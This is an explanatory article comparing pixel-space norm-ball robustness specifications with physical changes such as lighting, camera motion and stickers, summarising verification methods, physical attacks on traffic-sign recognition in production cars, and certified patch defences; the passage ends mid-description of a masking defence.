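# Physical changes and pixel-space norm balls in robustness specifications for machine perception

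## What a robustness specification says and how a camera makes an image

Cars, aircraft and robots increasingly use neural networks to interpret data from cameras and other sensors. A robustness specification for such a network states precisely which input changes the network must withstand and what conditions its output must then satisfy. Engineers can test whether a network meets its specification on examples, or they can try to prove it through formal verification, which treats the network as a mathematical function and checks whether any permitted input violates the requirement. Most work in the field uses specifications that permit tiny, independent changes to the pixels of a given image. On a road or a runway, images change for physical reasons, such as someone putting a sticker on a sign, the sun going behind a cloud, or the vehicle moving half a metre. Whether a proof about tiny pixel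 changes also applies to a sticker or a moving camera is an open problem, and researchers have proposed several other kinds of specification in response.

### Images, distances and the local robustness property

A greyscale image of height h and width w is a list of h × w numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A colour image has three such lists, for red, green and blue. Each photograph in CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour images, is therefore 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. A classifier is a function f that takes all the numbers of an image, x, and returns one score per class. The label of x is the class with the highest score.

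To say that a changed image x′ is close to x, one needs a measure of the difference z = x′ − x. Three are in wide use, and *Feature Squeezing* (2017), a paper on detecting manipulated inputs, has compact formulas for them:

- L∞: ‖z‖∞ = max |zᵢ|, the largest change to any single value.
- L2: ‖z‖₂ = √(Σ zᵢ²), the ordinary Euclidean length.
- L0: ‖z‖₀ = the number of i with zᵢ ≠ 0, which counts the changed values and ignores how far they moved.

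These can disagree sharply. Shift every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255, two steps on the usual 8-bit scale, and the L∞ distance is 0.008, the L2 distance 0.43 and the L0 distance 3,072. Turn a single value from 0 to 1 instead, and all three distances equal 1. (L0 is not a norm in the strict sense, since doubling z does not double it, but the literature treats it as one of the family.)

The norm ball of radius ε around x is the set of all images within that distance:

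B(x, ε) = { x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε }

Under L∞ the ball is a box in which each value can vary from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε independently of the others.

A norm ball is one choice of perturbation set, the set S(x) of all inputs that the specification allows in place of x. Local robustness is then the following property:

for all x′ in S(x): label(x′) = label(x)

It is a special case of the form used in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026), where a specification is a pair of conditions, Φ on the input and Ψ on the output, and the verification problem is whether Ψ(f(x′)) holds for every x′ that satisfies Φ. The output condition can concern things other than labels. For example, it could require that a detector's score stay above a threshold, or that an estimated distance stay within a metre of the truth.

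The property is local, meaning that a proof for one image x does not establish it for another. It also does not require the label to be correct, so a network that labels every image "stop sign" is robust on every image. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that have a certificate. A certificate is a proof, or a statement with a stated probability of error, that the output property holds throughout the perturbation set.

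### How a verifier answers

Sampling cannot prove that a network is robust, because even a small ball contains far too many images to try. A verifier instead works with the whole set S(x) at once. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) expresses this task as minimising the margin, which is the score of the original label minus the score of a rival class, over S(x). If the minimum is positive for every rival, the network is robust at x.

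The exact minimum is hard to compute, so verifiers compute a lower bound for it. The simplest method starts with an interval for each input value and propagates these intervals through the network layer by layer. A weighted sum is smallest when every input with a positive weight is at the low end of its interval and every input with a negative weight is at the high end. The common activation function ReLU, max(0, t), also maps an interval to an interval. At the last layer, the verifier has a range that is guaranteed to contain every possible margin. Better tools propagate linear functions of the input instead of intervals, which preserves some information about how values vary together.

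Interval arithmetic can fail to prove a property that holds, and splitting the input range can fix this. Suppose a toy network's input t ranges from −1 to 1 and its margin is 1.5 − max(0, t) − max(0, −t). The true margin is 1.5 − |t|, which never falls below 0.5. Interval arithmetic puts each ReLU term between 0 and 1 and has to allow for both reaching 1 together, so it gives a lower bound of −0.5, which doesn't prove that the margin is positive. If we split the range at zero, the second term vanishes for t ≥ 0 and the first vanishes for t ≤ 0, so the lower bound is 0.5 in both cases. The two cases cover the whole range, so the margin is always positive. This method is called branch and bound, and it can require an enormous number of cases for a network with thousands of ReLUs.

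A query can end in three ways. The verifier may prove the property, or it may return a counterexample, a specific x′ in the perturbation set with the wrong output. It may also run out of time or precision while its lower bound is still negative. That leaves the property undecided and is not evidence that the network fails.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give a sense of what current tools can do. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry that searches for counterexamples and then computes bounds without any splitting, reached 544 proofs and 1,007 counterexamples. Hardware and tuning account for part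 of the difference, but as one would expect, a search that takes little compute finds most of the counterexamples, and more elaborate methods mainly add proofs. Many of the queries do not involve images (the benchmarks include aircraft collision avoidance and power grids), so the totals do not measure how robust vision networks are.

Six networks in the same competition give better evidence on that point, because their developer trained them specifically to be easy to certify. One CIFAR-10 network classifies 83.54% of test images correctly, and its certified accuracy is 66.04% at an L∞ radius of 2/255. The verifier reached its 1,000-second limit on another 6.58% of images. A network of the same design trained for a radius of 8/255 has 57.19% ordinary accuracy and 35.49% certified accuracy. So even for small images and networks trained to be certified, the radii are still only a few steps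 on the 8-bit scale.

Counterexamples are also easier for an outsider to check than proofs. Anyone can run the network on a proposed counterexample, and the competition's organisers did so. Accepting a claimed proof usually means trusting the tool that produced it, and Ladner and colleagues list checkable proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

### Statistical certificates and outer approximations

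Randomised smoothing provides a probabilistic guarantee instead of a deterministic proof. The system classifies many randomly altered copies of x, for instance with random noise on every pixel, and takes the majority label. If x moves a little, the new cloud of noisy copies mostly overlaps with the old one, so a large enough majority cannot flip. The size of the majority determines how far x may move. Nobody can compute that majority exactly for a deep network, so it has to be estimated from a finite sample, and an unlucky sample will overstate it. The certificate therefore comes with a stated probability of error, and it applies to the smoothed classifier, not the bare network. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) write that probabilistic methods scale well and handle any architecture as a black box, but give weaker guarantees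 than formal methods. Both judgements seem fair. A one-in-a-thousand chance that a certificate is wrong may be tolerable for one image but much less so for a fleet of vehicles that process millions.

Deterministic verifiers have a different difficulty with unusual perturbation sets. They mostly accept boxes and linear constraints as input, but the true set may be a curved sheet. The usual remedy is an outer approximation, a simpler set that contains the true one. If the verifier proves that the label holds on the larger set, it also holds on the true set. But the verifier may fail to prove this even when the label does hold on the true set.

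Suppose that two pixels brighten by the same amount, anywhere from 0 to 0.2. The true perturbation set is a line segment, but the smallest box around it also lets either pixel brighten by 0.2 while the other stays unchanged. Suppose also that the network's margin equals 0.1 minus the change in contrast between the two pixels. On the segment, the contrast never changes, so the margin stays at 0.1 and the network is robust. At a corner of the box where only one pixel brightens, the contrast changes by 0.2 and the margin drops to −0.1. The verifier will return that corner as a counterexample, which is correct for the box, but no uniform brightening produces that image.

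The competition's MetaRoom benchmark is built this way. Its proposers simulated a camera that shifts or turns slightly in a room, recorded the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes during the movement, and gave those limits to the verifiers. The example movements in the benchmark's description are a hundredth of a millimetre and 0.00025 degrees. A larger movement would make each pixel pass over more of the scene and enlarge the box.

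### From scene to pixel

What the box leaves out is how the pixels came to have their values. Light leaves a source, meets surfaces that reflect, transmit or absorb it, and some of it reaches the camera. Which surfaces the camera records, and where in the image, depends on its pose: three coordinates for position and three angles for orientation. In the pinhole model, the standard idealisation, a point at sideways offset X and depth Z from the camera lands at horizontal image coordinate

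u = u₀ + F · X / Z

where F is the focal length in pixels and u₀ the image centre; the vertical coordinate follows the same rule. With F = 1,000, a point half a metre off the axis lands 25 pixels from the centre at a depth of 20 metres and 50 pixels from it at 10 metres. Because of the division by Z, near and far points move by different amounts when the camera does. (For a flat surface the result has a tidy closed form, the homography.)

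Unlike the pinhole model, a real lens blurs the image and bends straight lines, though calibration can measure the bending and software can undo it. *veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026) studies an airborne infrared system for spotting wildfires, in which an early fire is smaller than one pixel and the optics alone determine its apparent shape. The fire's light spreads over about 5 by 5 pixels, and the spread differs between sensors of the same model because of manufacturing tolerances.

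The sensor then turns light into numbers. Exposure and gain scale the signal, and verification work commonly models such changes as αξ + β, where α controls contrast and β controls brightness. Values above 1 are clipped to 1, and values below 0 are clipped to 0. Random noise enters each pixel separately, and 8-bit storage rounds the result to multiples of 1/255.

Software often resamples the image afterwards, to correct lens distortion, to fit the network's input size or, in verification, to compute a shifted or rotated version. The new pixel positions fall between the old ones. Bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of the four nearest pixels, with weights that shrink linearly with distance, so a position a quarter of the way from a black pixel (0) to a white one (1) gets the value 0.25. As Batten and colleagues note, the resulting pixel value changes continuously with position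 but has kinks where the position crosses from one grid cell into the next, which makes it awkward to bound.

All of this amounts to one function, the image formation model:

x = R(scene, light, camera)

Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, use a version of it with the image as a function of lighting and geometry. A physical perturbation changes the arguments of R, and a norm ball changes its output:

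physical: { R(scene′, light′, camera′) : arguments within stated ranges }

norm ball: { R(scene, light, camera) + z : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }

The physical set may have only one or two free parameters, but each can change thousands of pixels together. In the norm ball, every pixel can change independently, but only by a small amount. Sensor noise is the physical effect most like the ball because it also acts on each pixel separately. Durand and colleagues point out that a large enough ball would also contain the images from a moved camera, but it would contain so many others that the bounds would be useless for proof.

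A specification can instead set its limits on the arguments of R. Refaeli and colleagues do this for the wildfire detector by requiring the detection score to stay above the alarm threshold for every position of the fire within the pixel, every blur width in the manufacturing range and every intensity between two limits. The verifier can handle these four varying numbers because the researchers place a model of the blur in front of the detector and treat the two as one network. Any such proof depends on the model's accuracy. The renderer of Liu and colleagues, for example, assumes matte surfaces, distant light sources and light that bounces once, so a proof that uses it would not cover the glare from a wet sign.

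Norm balls need no such model, which largely explains why they became the default. An early justification, given in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), was that 8-bit images discard everything below 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no reason to respond to a perturbation smaller than this at every pixel. This argument covers only perturbations below 1/255, and the radii for the CIFAR-10 networks above are two and eight times as large. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes the L∞ norm as "a reasonable but arbitrary choice" and notes that changing one corner pixel by ε and changing the whole image by ε have the same size under it.

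Practical convenience probably mattered more. Defining a norm ball around an image takes only a choice of norm and one number, ε. The L∞ and L2 balls are convex, so the straight line between any two members stays inside the set, which suits the methods that compute bounds. An L∞ query is a lower and an upper limit for each input, so any tool can read it and two laboratories can compare results at the same ε. Liu and colleagues, who argue for replacing pixel balls with limits on physical parameters, acknowledge the "simplicity and well-posedness" of pixel balls as a research problem. They object that the perturbations inside the ball do not correspond to anything that happens in front of a camera.

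## How far ordinary physical changes move an image in pixel norms

The gap between norm balls and physical changes is easy to measure on one small picture. A 32×32 colour photograph of a road sign has 3,072 values. Within the L∞ ball of radius 8/255 (about 0.031) around it, the largest possible L2 distance from the photograph is 8/255 × √3,072 = 1.74, reached when every value moves by the full 8/255. The table compares these limits with several changes to the picture.

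| Change | Values changed | L∞ | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of the 8/255 ball | 3,072 | 0.031 | 1.74 |
| Sensor noise, standard deviation 1/255 | nearly all | about 0.015 | 0.22 |
| Every value brighter by 0.1 | 3,072 | 0.1 | 5.5 |
| 6×6-pixel sticker, each value changed by 0.8 | 108 | 0.8 | 8.3 |
| Black-white edge moves by a quarter of a pixel | 96 | 0.25 | 2.4 |
| Black-white edge moves by one pixel | 96 | 1 | 9.8 |

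The sticker covers 36 pixels with three values each, so it changes 108 values, or 3.5% of the image's values. Its L2 distance is 0.8 × √108, or about 8.3. The edge runs from the top of the picture to the bottom. When it moves by one pixel, a column of 32 pixels turns from black to white, so 96 values change by 1.

A smaller movement changes that column by less, because bilinear interpolation mixes black and white in proportion to the movement. The image stays inside the ball only if the edge moves by no more than 0.031 of a pixel. For the pinhole camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sign 60 centimetres wide at 20 metres covers 30 pixels, and a sideways camera movement of about 0.6 millimetres reaches that limit. Real lenses soften edges, which reduces the change somewhat. But if the transition from black to white took four pixels, a one-pixel shift would still change some values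 by 0.25, eight times the radius.

Only the sensor noise stays inside the ball. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1/255, the largest of the 3,072 errors is typically about half the radius. A certificate at 8/255 therefore establishes, for practical purposes, that this noise will not change the label of this picture. But if the standard deviation doubles to 2/255, about 18% of noisy copies have at least one value outside the ball. The certificate also covers rounding to 8 bits, a uniform brightening of up to 0.031, and any combination of effects that moves no value by more than 0.031 in total, including the worst one an attacker could compute.

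### Why a larger ball does not solve the problem

Enlarging an L∞ ball to contain the other changes fails once its radius ε reaches 0.5. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so a uniform mid-grey image, in which every value is 0.5, lies within the ball of radius 0.5 around every image. If a network were robust at this radius on one picture that it labels "stop" and on another that it labels "speed limit", it would have to give the grey image both labels, which is impossible. The sticker needs a radius of 0.8 and the one-pixel shift a radius of 1, so no network can be robust on balls that contain such changes around two pictures with different labels. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) gives the best possible accuracy at a radius of 0.5 as one half, which is chance level for two equally common classes.

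For real photographs the limit is lower. If two images with different labels are a distance d apart in L2 or L∞, the image halfway between them is d/2 from each, so a network cannot be robust at both with a radius of d/2. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) lists the smallest distances between differently labelled images in samples from several collections. In GTS, a set of traffic-sign photographs with 43 classes and the same 32×32 colour format, the smallest distances are 0.07 in L∞ and 0.90 in L2, which give limits of 0.035 and 0.45. The brightness change, at 5.5, is about twelve times the L2 limit. For CIFAR-10 the smallest L2 distance is 3.61, which gives a limit of 1.8. The brightness change, the sticker and the one-pixel shift all exceed it.

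These limits come from the closest pair in each sample. Most images are farther from the nearest image with a different label, so a verifier could certify a larger ball around many of them. The closest traffic signs are probably dark photographs in which every value is near zero, though the table of distances does not show this. Labelling errors can also reduce the distance to zero. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) had to exclude a photograph that appears twice in a collection of house numbers, once labelled "one" and once labelled "five".

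A radius of 0.1, enough for the brightness change, is just within the L∞ limit for CIFAR-10. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) gives that limit as 0.106. The same paper constructs a two-layer network that would achieve 100% certified accuracy on a given collection of images at that collection's limit. The network works by finding the nearest stored image, so the construction shows that the requirement is consistent for those images, but not that a network can meet it on new photographs. Even at 8/255, less than a third of 0.1, the CIFAR-10 network from the 2026 verification competition had a certified accuracy of only about 35%.

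It is also unclear whether a network should keep its label throughout such a ball. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) asked 399 online participants to choose the right label for small images. Some participants saw unaltered images, and others saw images that the researchers had altered, within a fixed distance, to mislead both people and a network. With an L∞ distance of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, people's accuracy fell from 91% to 36%. With an L2 distance of 6, it fell from 93% to 57%. For L0, the researchers used handwritten digits, and one of them redrew 75 digits by hand, changing 4.5% of the pixels on average. People labelled 95% of the original digits correctly and 3% of the redrawn ones.

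These budgets are close to what the harmless changes require. The brightness change needs 0.1 in L∞ or 5.5 in L2, and the sticker alters 3.5% of the pixels. So a ball big enough for either change can also contain pictures that people would label differently, and a network that kept its label on those pictures would be wrong. This evidence is limited, because a few pixels can turn one handwritten digit into another more easily than one road sign into another. On the CIFAR-10 images, the participants' confidence also fell along with their accuracy, so some were probably guessing at a spoiled picture.

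### Size, place and dependence

The changes in the table fall outside the ball for different reasons. Uniform brightening falls outside because its size, 0.1, exceeds the ball's radius of 0.031. A ball of radius 0.1 would contain it.

A specification for stickers also has to state which region of the image may change. An L∞ ball that contains the image with the sticker also allows the other 2,964 values to change by up to 0.8, although the sticker doesn't affect them. An L0 ball that permits 108 changed values is a closer fit, but it also contains images in which those changes are scattered across the whole picture.

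The remaining cause of mismatch is dependence between pixels: brightening raises all the values together, while a ball lets each move on its own. The effect on a verifier is easiest to see for a linear score Σ wᵢxᵢ, where the wᵢ are fixed weights. The largest possible change in the score is

ball of radius ε: ε · Σ |wᵢ|

uniform brightening by up to ε: ε · |Σ wᵢ|

Suppose half of the weights are 0.01 and half are −0.01. With ε = 0.1, the ball permits the score to change by 3.07, because the worst-case image in it raises the values with positive weights and lowers the others. Uniform brightening changes the score by exactly 0, because the weights cancel. Enlarging the ball widens the gap, since the worst-case change grows with ε and the change from brightening stays at 0. A moving edge involves all three causes at once, because the values change a lot, they change only along the edge, and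 the distance the edge has moved determines all of them.

### Measured distances for rotated and shifted photographs

A black-white edge is an extreme case, but ordinary photographs can also move far in pixel norms. Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, scaled, rotated and shifted every image in the CIFAR-10 test set, using bilinear interpolation, and measured the distance between each original and its altered copy in L1 (the sum of all the absolute changes), L2 and L∞. They plotted the three distributions and report that no pair fell within the norm balls used in the robustness literature. The result depends on the size of the transformations, since a rotation by a tiny fraction of a degree would stay inside.

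Sharif and colleagues give figures for two such pairs, 32×32 images of a dog and a horse that earlier researchers had rotated and shifted slightly until a network mislabelled them. At least 3,010 of the 3,072 values changed in each pair. The L2 distances were at least 15.83, nine times the 1.74 limit, and the L∞ distances were at least 0.87. The two versions of each image look much the same to a person. The L2 distances exceed the single edge's 9.8 because a photograph has detail nearly everywhere, and rotating and shifting the image moves all of that detail.

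A network could still tolerate changes far outside the ball that its developers trained it on. Rowe and colleagues tested this by training CIFAR-10 networks in several ways and attacking each one. Their spatial attack tries 300 combinations of a rotation of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to three pixels in each direction. An image counts as correct only if the network labels it correctly under all 300. Their L∞ attack has a radius of 0.031. The combined attack adds an L∞ perturbation to the rotated and shifted image. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

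| Training | Unaltered images | Rotation and shift | L∞ attack | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.68 | 25.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Against L∞ changes | 84.92 | 18.51 | 53.01 | 3.52 |
| Against rotation and shift | 94.91 | 81.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Alternating between both and their combination | 83.65 | 76.01 | 49.45 | 35.33 |

Training against L∞ changes gave no protection against rotation and shift, and the network did slightly worse against them than the ordinary one. Training against rotation and shift did not protect against L∞ changes either. These figures come from attacks rather than proofs, so the true worst-case accuracies may be lower. A rotation of 30 degrees is also more than most road signs undergo. But the experiment shows that a network trained to resist changes inside the ball can still be vulnerable to modest changes outside it.

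### The dispute over norm-ball certificates

Norm balls were already the standard setting for research on defences when Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued, in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, that this setting matched no real security problem. It assumes an attacker who receives a randomly chosen image and may add any perturbation up to a fixed norm. They looked for an existing product whose attackers would need to make an undetectable change, and found no compelling example. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. Self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because signs also blow over in the wind. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues therefore doubted that a classifier which tolerates tiny changes but does worse on ordinary signs would be an improvement. In the experiment by Rowe and colleagues,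 L∞ training did lower accuracy on unaltered images, by almost nine percentage points.

Much of this criticism concerns attackers, but another point in the same paper also applies to robustness specifications that assume no attacker. Gilmer and colleagues observe that shifting an image by one pixel is subtle to a person but, for most images, a large change in any of these norms. They add that increasing ε does not solve the problem, because the images at a given distance include some that look almost unchanged and some that look obviously different.

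In *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) argue that it is. They treat robustness in a norm ball as a minimal requirement, because a network whose label flips after an imperceptible change is relying on something irrelevant to what the picture shows. This seems right, though a network that meets the requirement can still fail when a sticker is added. They also point out that the methods carry over to rotations, which researchers certify by bounding the angle, since an interval of angles is itself a small norm ball. That is a good reason to keep the mathematics but not the limits on pixels, because the ball now limits a physical quantity. They cite findings that robustness in a norm ball can also improve robustness to other changes, but the L∞-trained network of Rowe and colleagues is a clear counterexample for rotations and shifts.

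Mangal and colleagues' argument about alternatives is more persuasive. Ideally, one would certify that the label stays the same for every image that looks the same to a person, but they argue that nobody can write this condition down formally. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) compared several measures, including pixel norms and distances inside a neural network, with people's judgements of when two images become noticeably different, and none of them matched. Using a second network to measure similarity creates a new weakness, because an attacker may fool it and the classifier together. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) found that imperceptible perturbations often overturn the judgements of such metrics. However, this objection applies to similarity in general, whereas "the camera turns by at most two degrees" is a precise statement that requires no theory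 of human perception.

Certificates also have a clear advantage over testing with attacks. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 published defences that later, better attacks showed to be weaker than reported. Mangal and colleagues prove that a network's certified accuracy is a lower bound on its accuracy against every attacker who stays within ε, including those using methods not yet invented. This bound applies to the whole population of images, and a test set only estimates it. The proof assumes that images with different true labels are at least 2ε apart and that the true label is constant within ε of each image. For the traffic signs, 2ε at 8/255 is 0.063 and the closest pair in the sample is 0.07 apart, so the separation condition narrowly holds. It fails at ε = 0.1, where 2ε is 0.2.

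The guarantee also depends on the software that issues the certificate. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) reports three flaws in a published certifier by Leino and colleagues. The certifier relies on a bound on how fast the network's output can change, and in one case a bug made that bound far too small. As a result, it certified predictions that were not robust, and the researchers found counterexamples for 8,682 of the test points it had certified at a radius of 1.58. Someone could exploit this by publishing a network that appears robust to anyone who checks it with that certifier. The researchers' remedy is a certifier with a formal proof of correctness.

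The most recent critics, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), accept the mathematics of certificates but question what users will take from it. They argue in *Position* that certificates may produce "more security theater than actual security". They note that norm-ball certificates are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts, and that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to look for a counterexample. They answer the objection that partial protection is still protection by arguing that people who hear the word "guarantee" may neglect other safeguards. This is plausible, but they support it mainly by comparison with privacy guarantees rather than with studies of people who use certificates.

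Their central observation is that a certificate cannot show whether someone has already tampered with the image, because it does not require the label to be correct. Researchers can check predictions against the true labels in a test set, but a deployed network receives images without true labels. If a sticker makes the network classify a stop sign as a speed limit, the verifier may well find that every image within 8/255 of the stickered photograph gets the same wrong label, and it will then correctly certify the prediction "speed limit" as robust.

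## Stickers and patches on road signs

The best-known physical attack on a vision network puts a few black and white stickers on a stop sign. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, tested it on two networks that classify cropped pictures of road signs. One was trained on 17 common American signs and labelled 91% of its test images correctly. The other was trained on German signs, with American stop signs in place of the German ones, and labelled 95.7% correctly. The researchers had full access to both networks and wanted them to classify the stop sign as a particular speed limit sign.

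For the stationary tests, the researchers photographed each altered sign from 15 combinations of distance (1.5 to 12 metres) and angle (up to 60 degrees from head-on). For the drive-by tests, they filmed the sign with a smartphone on a car that approached from about 76 metres at up to 20 miles per hour, and classified every tenth frame. The table gives the percentage of images that received the chosen wrong label.

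| Change to the stop sign | Network | Stationary | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint pattern on a full-size printed poster | American signs | 100 | 100 |
| Stickers that resemble graffiti lettering | American signs | 66.7 | not tested |
| Black and white stickers | American signs | 100 | 84.8 |
| Black and white stickers | German signs | 80 | 87.5 |

The American-sign network labelled the unaltered stop sign correctly in every image, so the alterations caused these errors. But the researchers had cropped each image by hand. When they cropped the images partly at random, the black and white stickers produced the chosen label in about 70% of images for the American-sign network and 60% for the other. Most of the remaining labels were also wrong. A car has to find the sign in the whole scene before it can crop the image. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) recounts that Lu and colleagues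 soon showed that these stickers did not fool the leading detectors of 2017. Eykholt and colleagues replied with an improved version that fooled a detector.

The stickers had to be visible because a camera may not register a change of a few steps on the 8-bit scale, and a printer cannot reproduce every colour exactly. The amount of detail in the image also varies with distance and angle, and an attacker can alter the sign but not the background. Eykholt and colleagues therefore used strong contrast in a few places and made the result look like ordinary vandalism. The stickered sign is far outside any norm ball used for verification, as is the sticker in the previous section's table.

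These stickers were designed for one kind of sign. In the same year, Brown and colleagues introduced the universal patch in *Adversarial Patch*. This printable pattern works across many images, so an attacker can place it in a scene without already having a photograph of that scene.

### Tests on production cars

Earlier studies had tried such attacks on at most one commercial car model each. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four models from leading brands in the United States, all from the 2023 or 2024 model year. They used stickers meant to hide a sign from the car's sign recognition, made with three published methods, including the detector version of Eykholt and colleagues' method. The developers of these methods had not released their code, so Wang and colleagues had to reproduce all three. They also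 had no access to the cars' networks, so they designed each sticker on one of two public networks and hoped that the effect would transfer to the cars.

They drove each car past the sign at 5 miles per hour, on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, and repeated each test three times. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits (one does both), giving 30 combinations of method, public network, car and sign. In 28 combinations, the car recognised the sign every time. In the other two, the same car missed the stop sign in all three runs. The attacks' overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for transfer to unfamiliar networks.

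Part of the explanation may be that cars store signs in memory after detecting them. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the place where it had stood. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. A single detection is enough for such a car to store a sign, so an attack that hides a sign has to work at every moment when the car could detect it, while an attack that makes the car detect a sign that isn't there has to work only once.

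Suppose that a car has m separate opportunities to recognise a sign, and that an attack succeeds at each one independently with probability q. Then

chance that the sign stays hidden: qᵐ

chance that a false sign appears: 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

With q = 0.5 and m = 5, the chances are 3% and 97%, although both attacks succeed in half of the frames. Wang and colleagues use a more general formula, in which q depends on distance and m depends on the car's speed. They applied it to their copy of Eykholt and colleagues' method, on a network whose weights they knew. The stickers hid the stop sign in 56.8% of frames on average, but the formula gives a 6.6% chance of hiding it for a whole approach. The attack worked in every frame at 25 to 30 metres, but in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres.

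Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks, and the car that missed the stop sign had it. The unfamiliar networks probably matter at least as much. The formula also treats successive moments as independent, but a sticker that works at one moment is likely to work at the next. The test gave the cars many more chances to recognise the sign than an ordinary drive would, because a car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at the test speed of 5 miles per hour, compared with under 4 seconds at 30. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognising vehicles sold in the United States in 2023, but that estimate counts every sale by five brands, and they tested one model from each of four.

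False signs worked much better in a later test. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator to design 60-centimetre posters that look like street art or a logo but are detected as a traffic sign. In outdoor videos taken from up to 30 metres away, in sun, under cloud and at night, the detector reported the false sign in 83.3% of frames. The lowest rate was 47.8%, for the stop sign at night. Two production cars displayed the false sign in 97% of drives (ten drives per scenario). In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the poster showed a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one. These results fit the memory explanation, but they do not isolate the effect of memory, because Ma and colleagues used a newer method and their cars may have been different models.

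Ma and colleagues also tried several defences that come without proofs, including three programs that search for suspicious patches. The attack still succeeded 44% of the time against the most effective of the three, and the detector found only 4% of genuine signs with that program running. Another left 97% of genuine signs detectable but stopped few attacks. These results are a reason to want a certificate, which would cover patches that nobody has designed yet.

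### The patch specification

A certificate first needs a perturbation set. The usual one lets an attacker choose any values inside one region of limited size, at any position, and change nothing outside it:

S(x) = { (1 − P) ⊙ x + P ⊙ z : P in 𝒫, all values of z between 0 and 1 }

Here P is a grid the size of the image, with ones inside the patch and zeros elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies two grids position by position. The collection 𝒫 contains every region the specification permits. For example, *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) takes 𝒫 to be all square regions that meet a stated size limit.

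For a 5×5-pixel patch on a 32×32 image, 𝒫 contains 28 × 28 = 784 positions. At each position, 75 colour values can vary over their full range and the other 2,997 stay fixed. The perturbation set is therefore a union of 784 boxes. It is not convex, because averaging an image that has a patch in the top left corner with one that has a patch in the bottom right gives an image with two half-strength patches, which the specification does not allow.

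A verifier that propagates bounds could treat each patch position as a separate query. But each query would have 75 inputs that can take any value from 0 to 1, which tends to make the bounds loose. The methods with the best results remove parts of the image before passing it to the network. If the removed part includes the whole patch, the patch's values cannot affect the prediction, so there is no need to analyse the network's response to them.

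### Certificates from votes

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, built such a method from partial views of the image. In one variant, the network votes for a label based on a narrow vertical band, with the rest of the image blanked out. The band moves one column at a time and wraps round at the edge, so an image 32 columns wide produces 32 votes, and the method returns the label with the most votes. The method is related to randomised smoothing, but it uses every possible band rather than a random sample, so its certificate has no probability of error.

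A patch can affect only the votes of bands that overlap it. If the patch is p columns wide and the band is b columns wide, at most p + b − 1 bands do. Each of those votes can at worst move from the winning label to a rival, which reduces the winner's lead by two. So the patch cannot change the result if

lead > 2(p + b − 1)

If a patch is 5 columns wide and each band is 4 columns wide, at most 8 votes can change. If the network casts 26 votes for "stop", 4 for "speed limit" and 2 for "yield", the lead is 22. This exceeds 16, twice the number of votes that can change, so the image gets a certificate. In the worst case, 8 votes move from "stop" to "speed limit", and "stop" still wins by 18 to 12. If the original count is 22, 8 and 2, the lead is only 14. Moving 8 votes would then give "speed limit" a win by 16 to 14, so there is no certificate. A patch with this effect may not exist, since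 the bound assumes that an attacker could redirect all 8 votes at once.

This argument works for any network, but each vote is based on an eighth of the image, which is often too little to recognise what the image shows.

### Certificates from masks

PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal published in 2022, does the opposite, hiding a small part of the image and leaving the rest visible. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies it to road signs and describes the algorithm. The algorithm uses a fixed set of square masks, arranged so that at least one completely covers any permitted patch. If the masks start every s pixels, a mask width of p + s − 1 pixels is enough to cover a patch p pixels wide. For a 5-pixel patch on a 32-pixel image, a 6×6 grid of 9-pixel masks starting every 5 pixels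 is enough.

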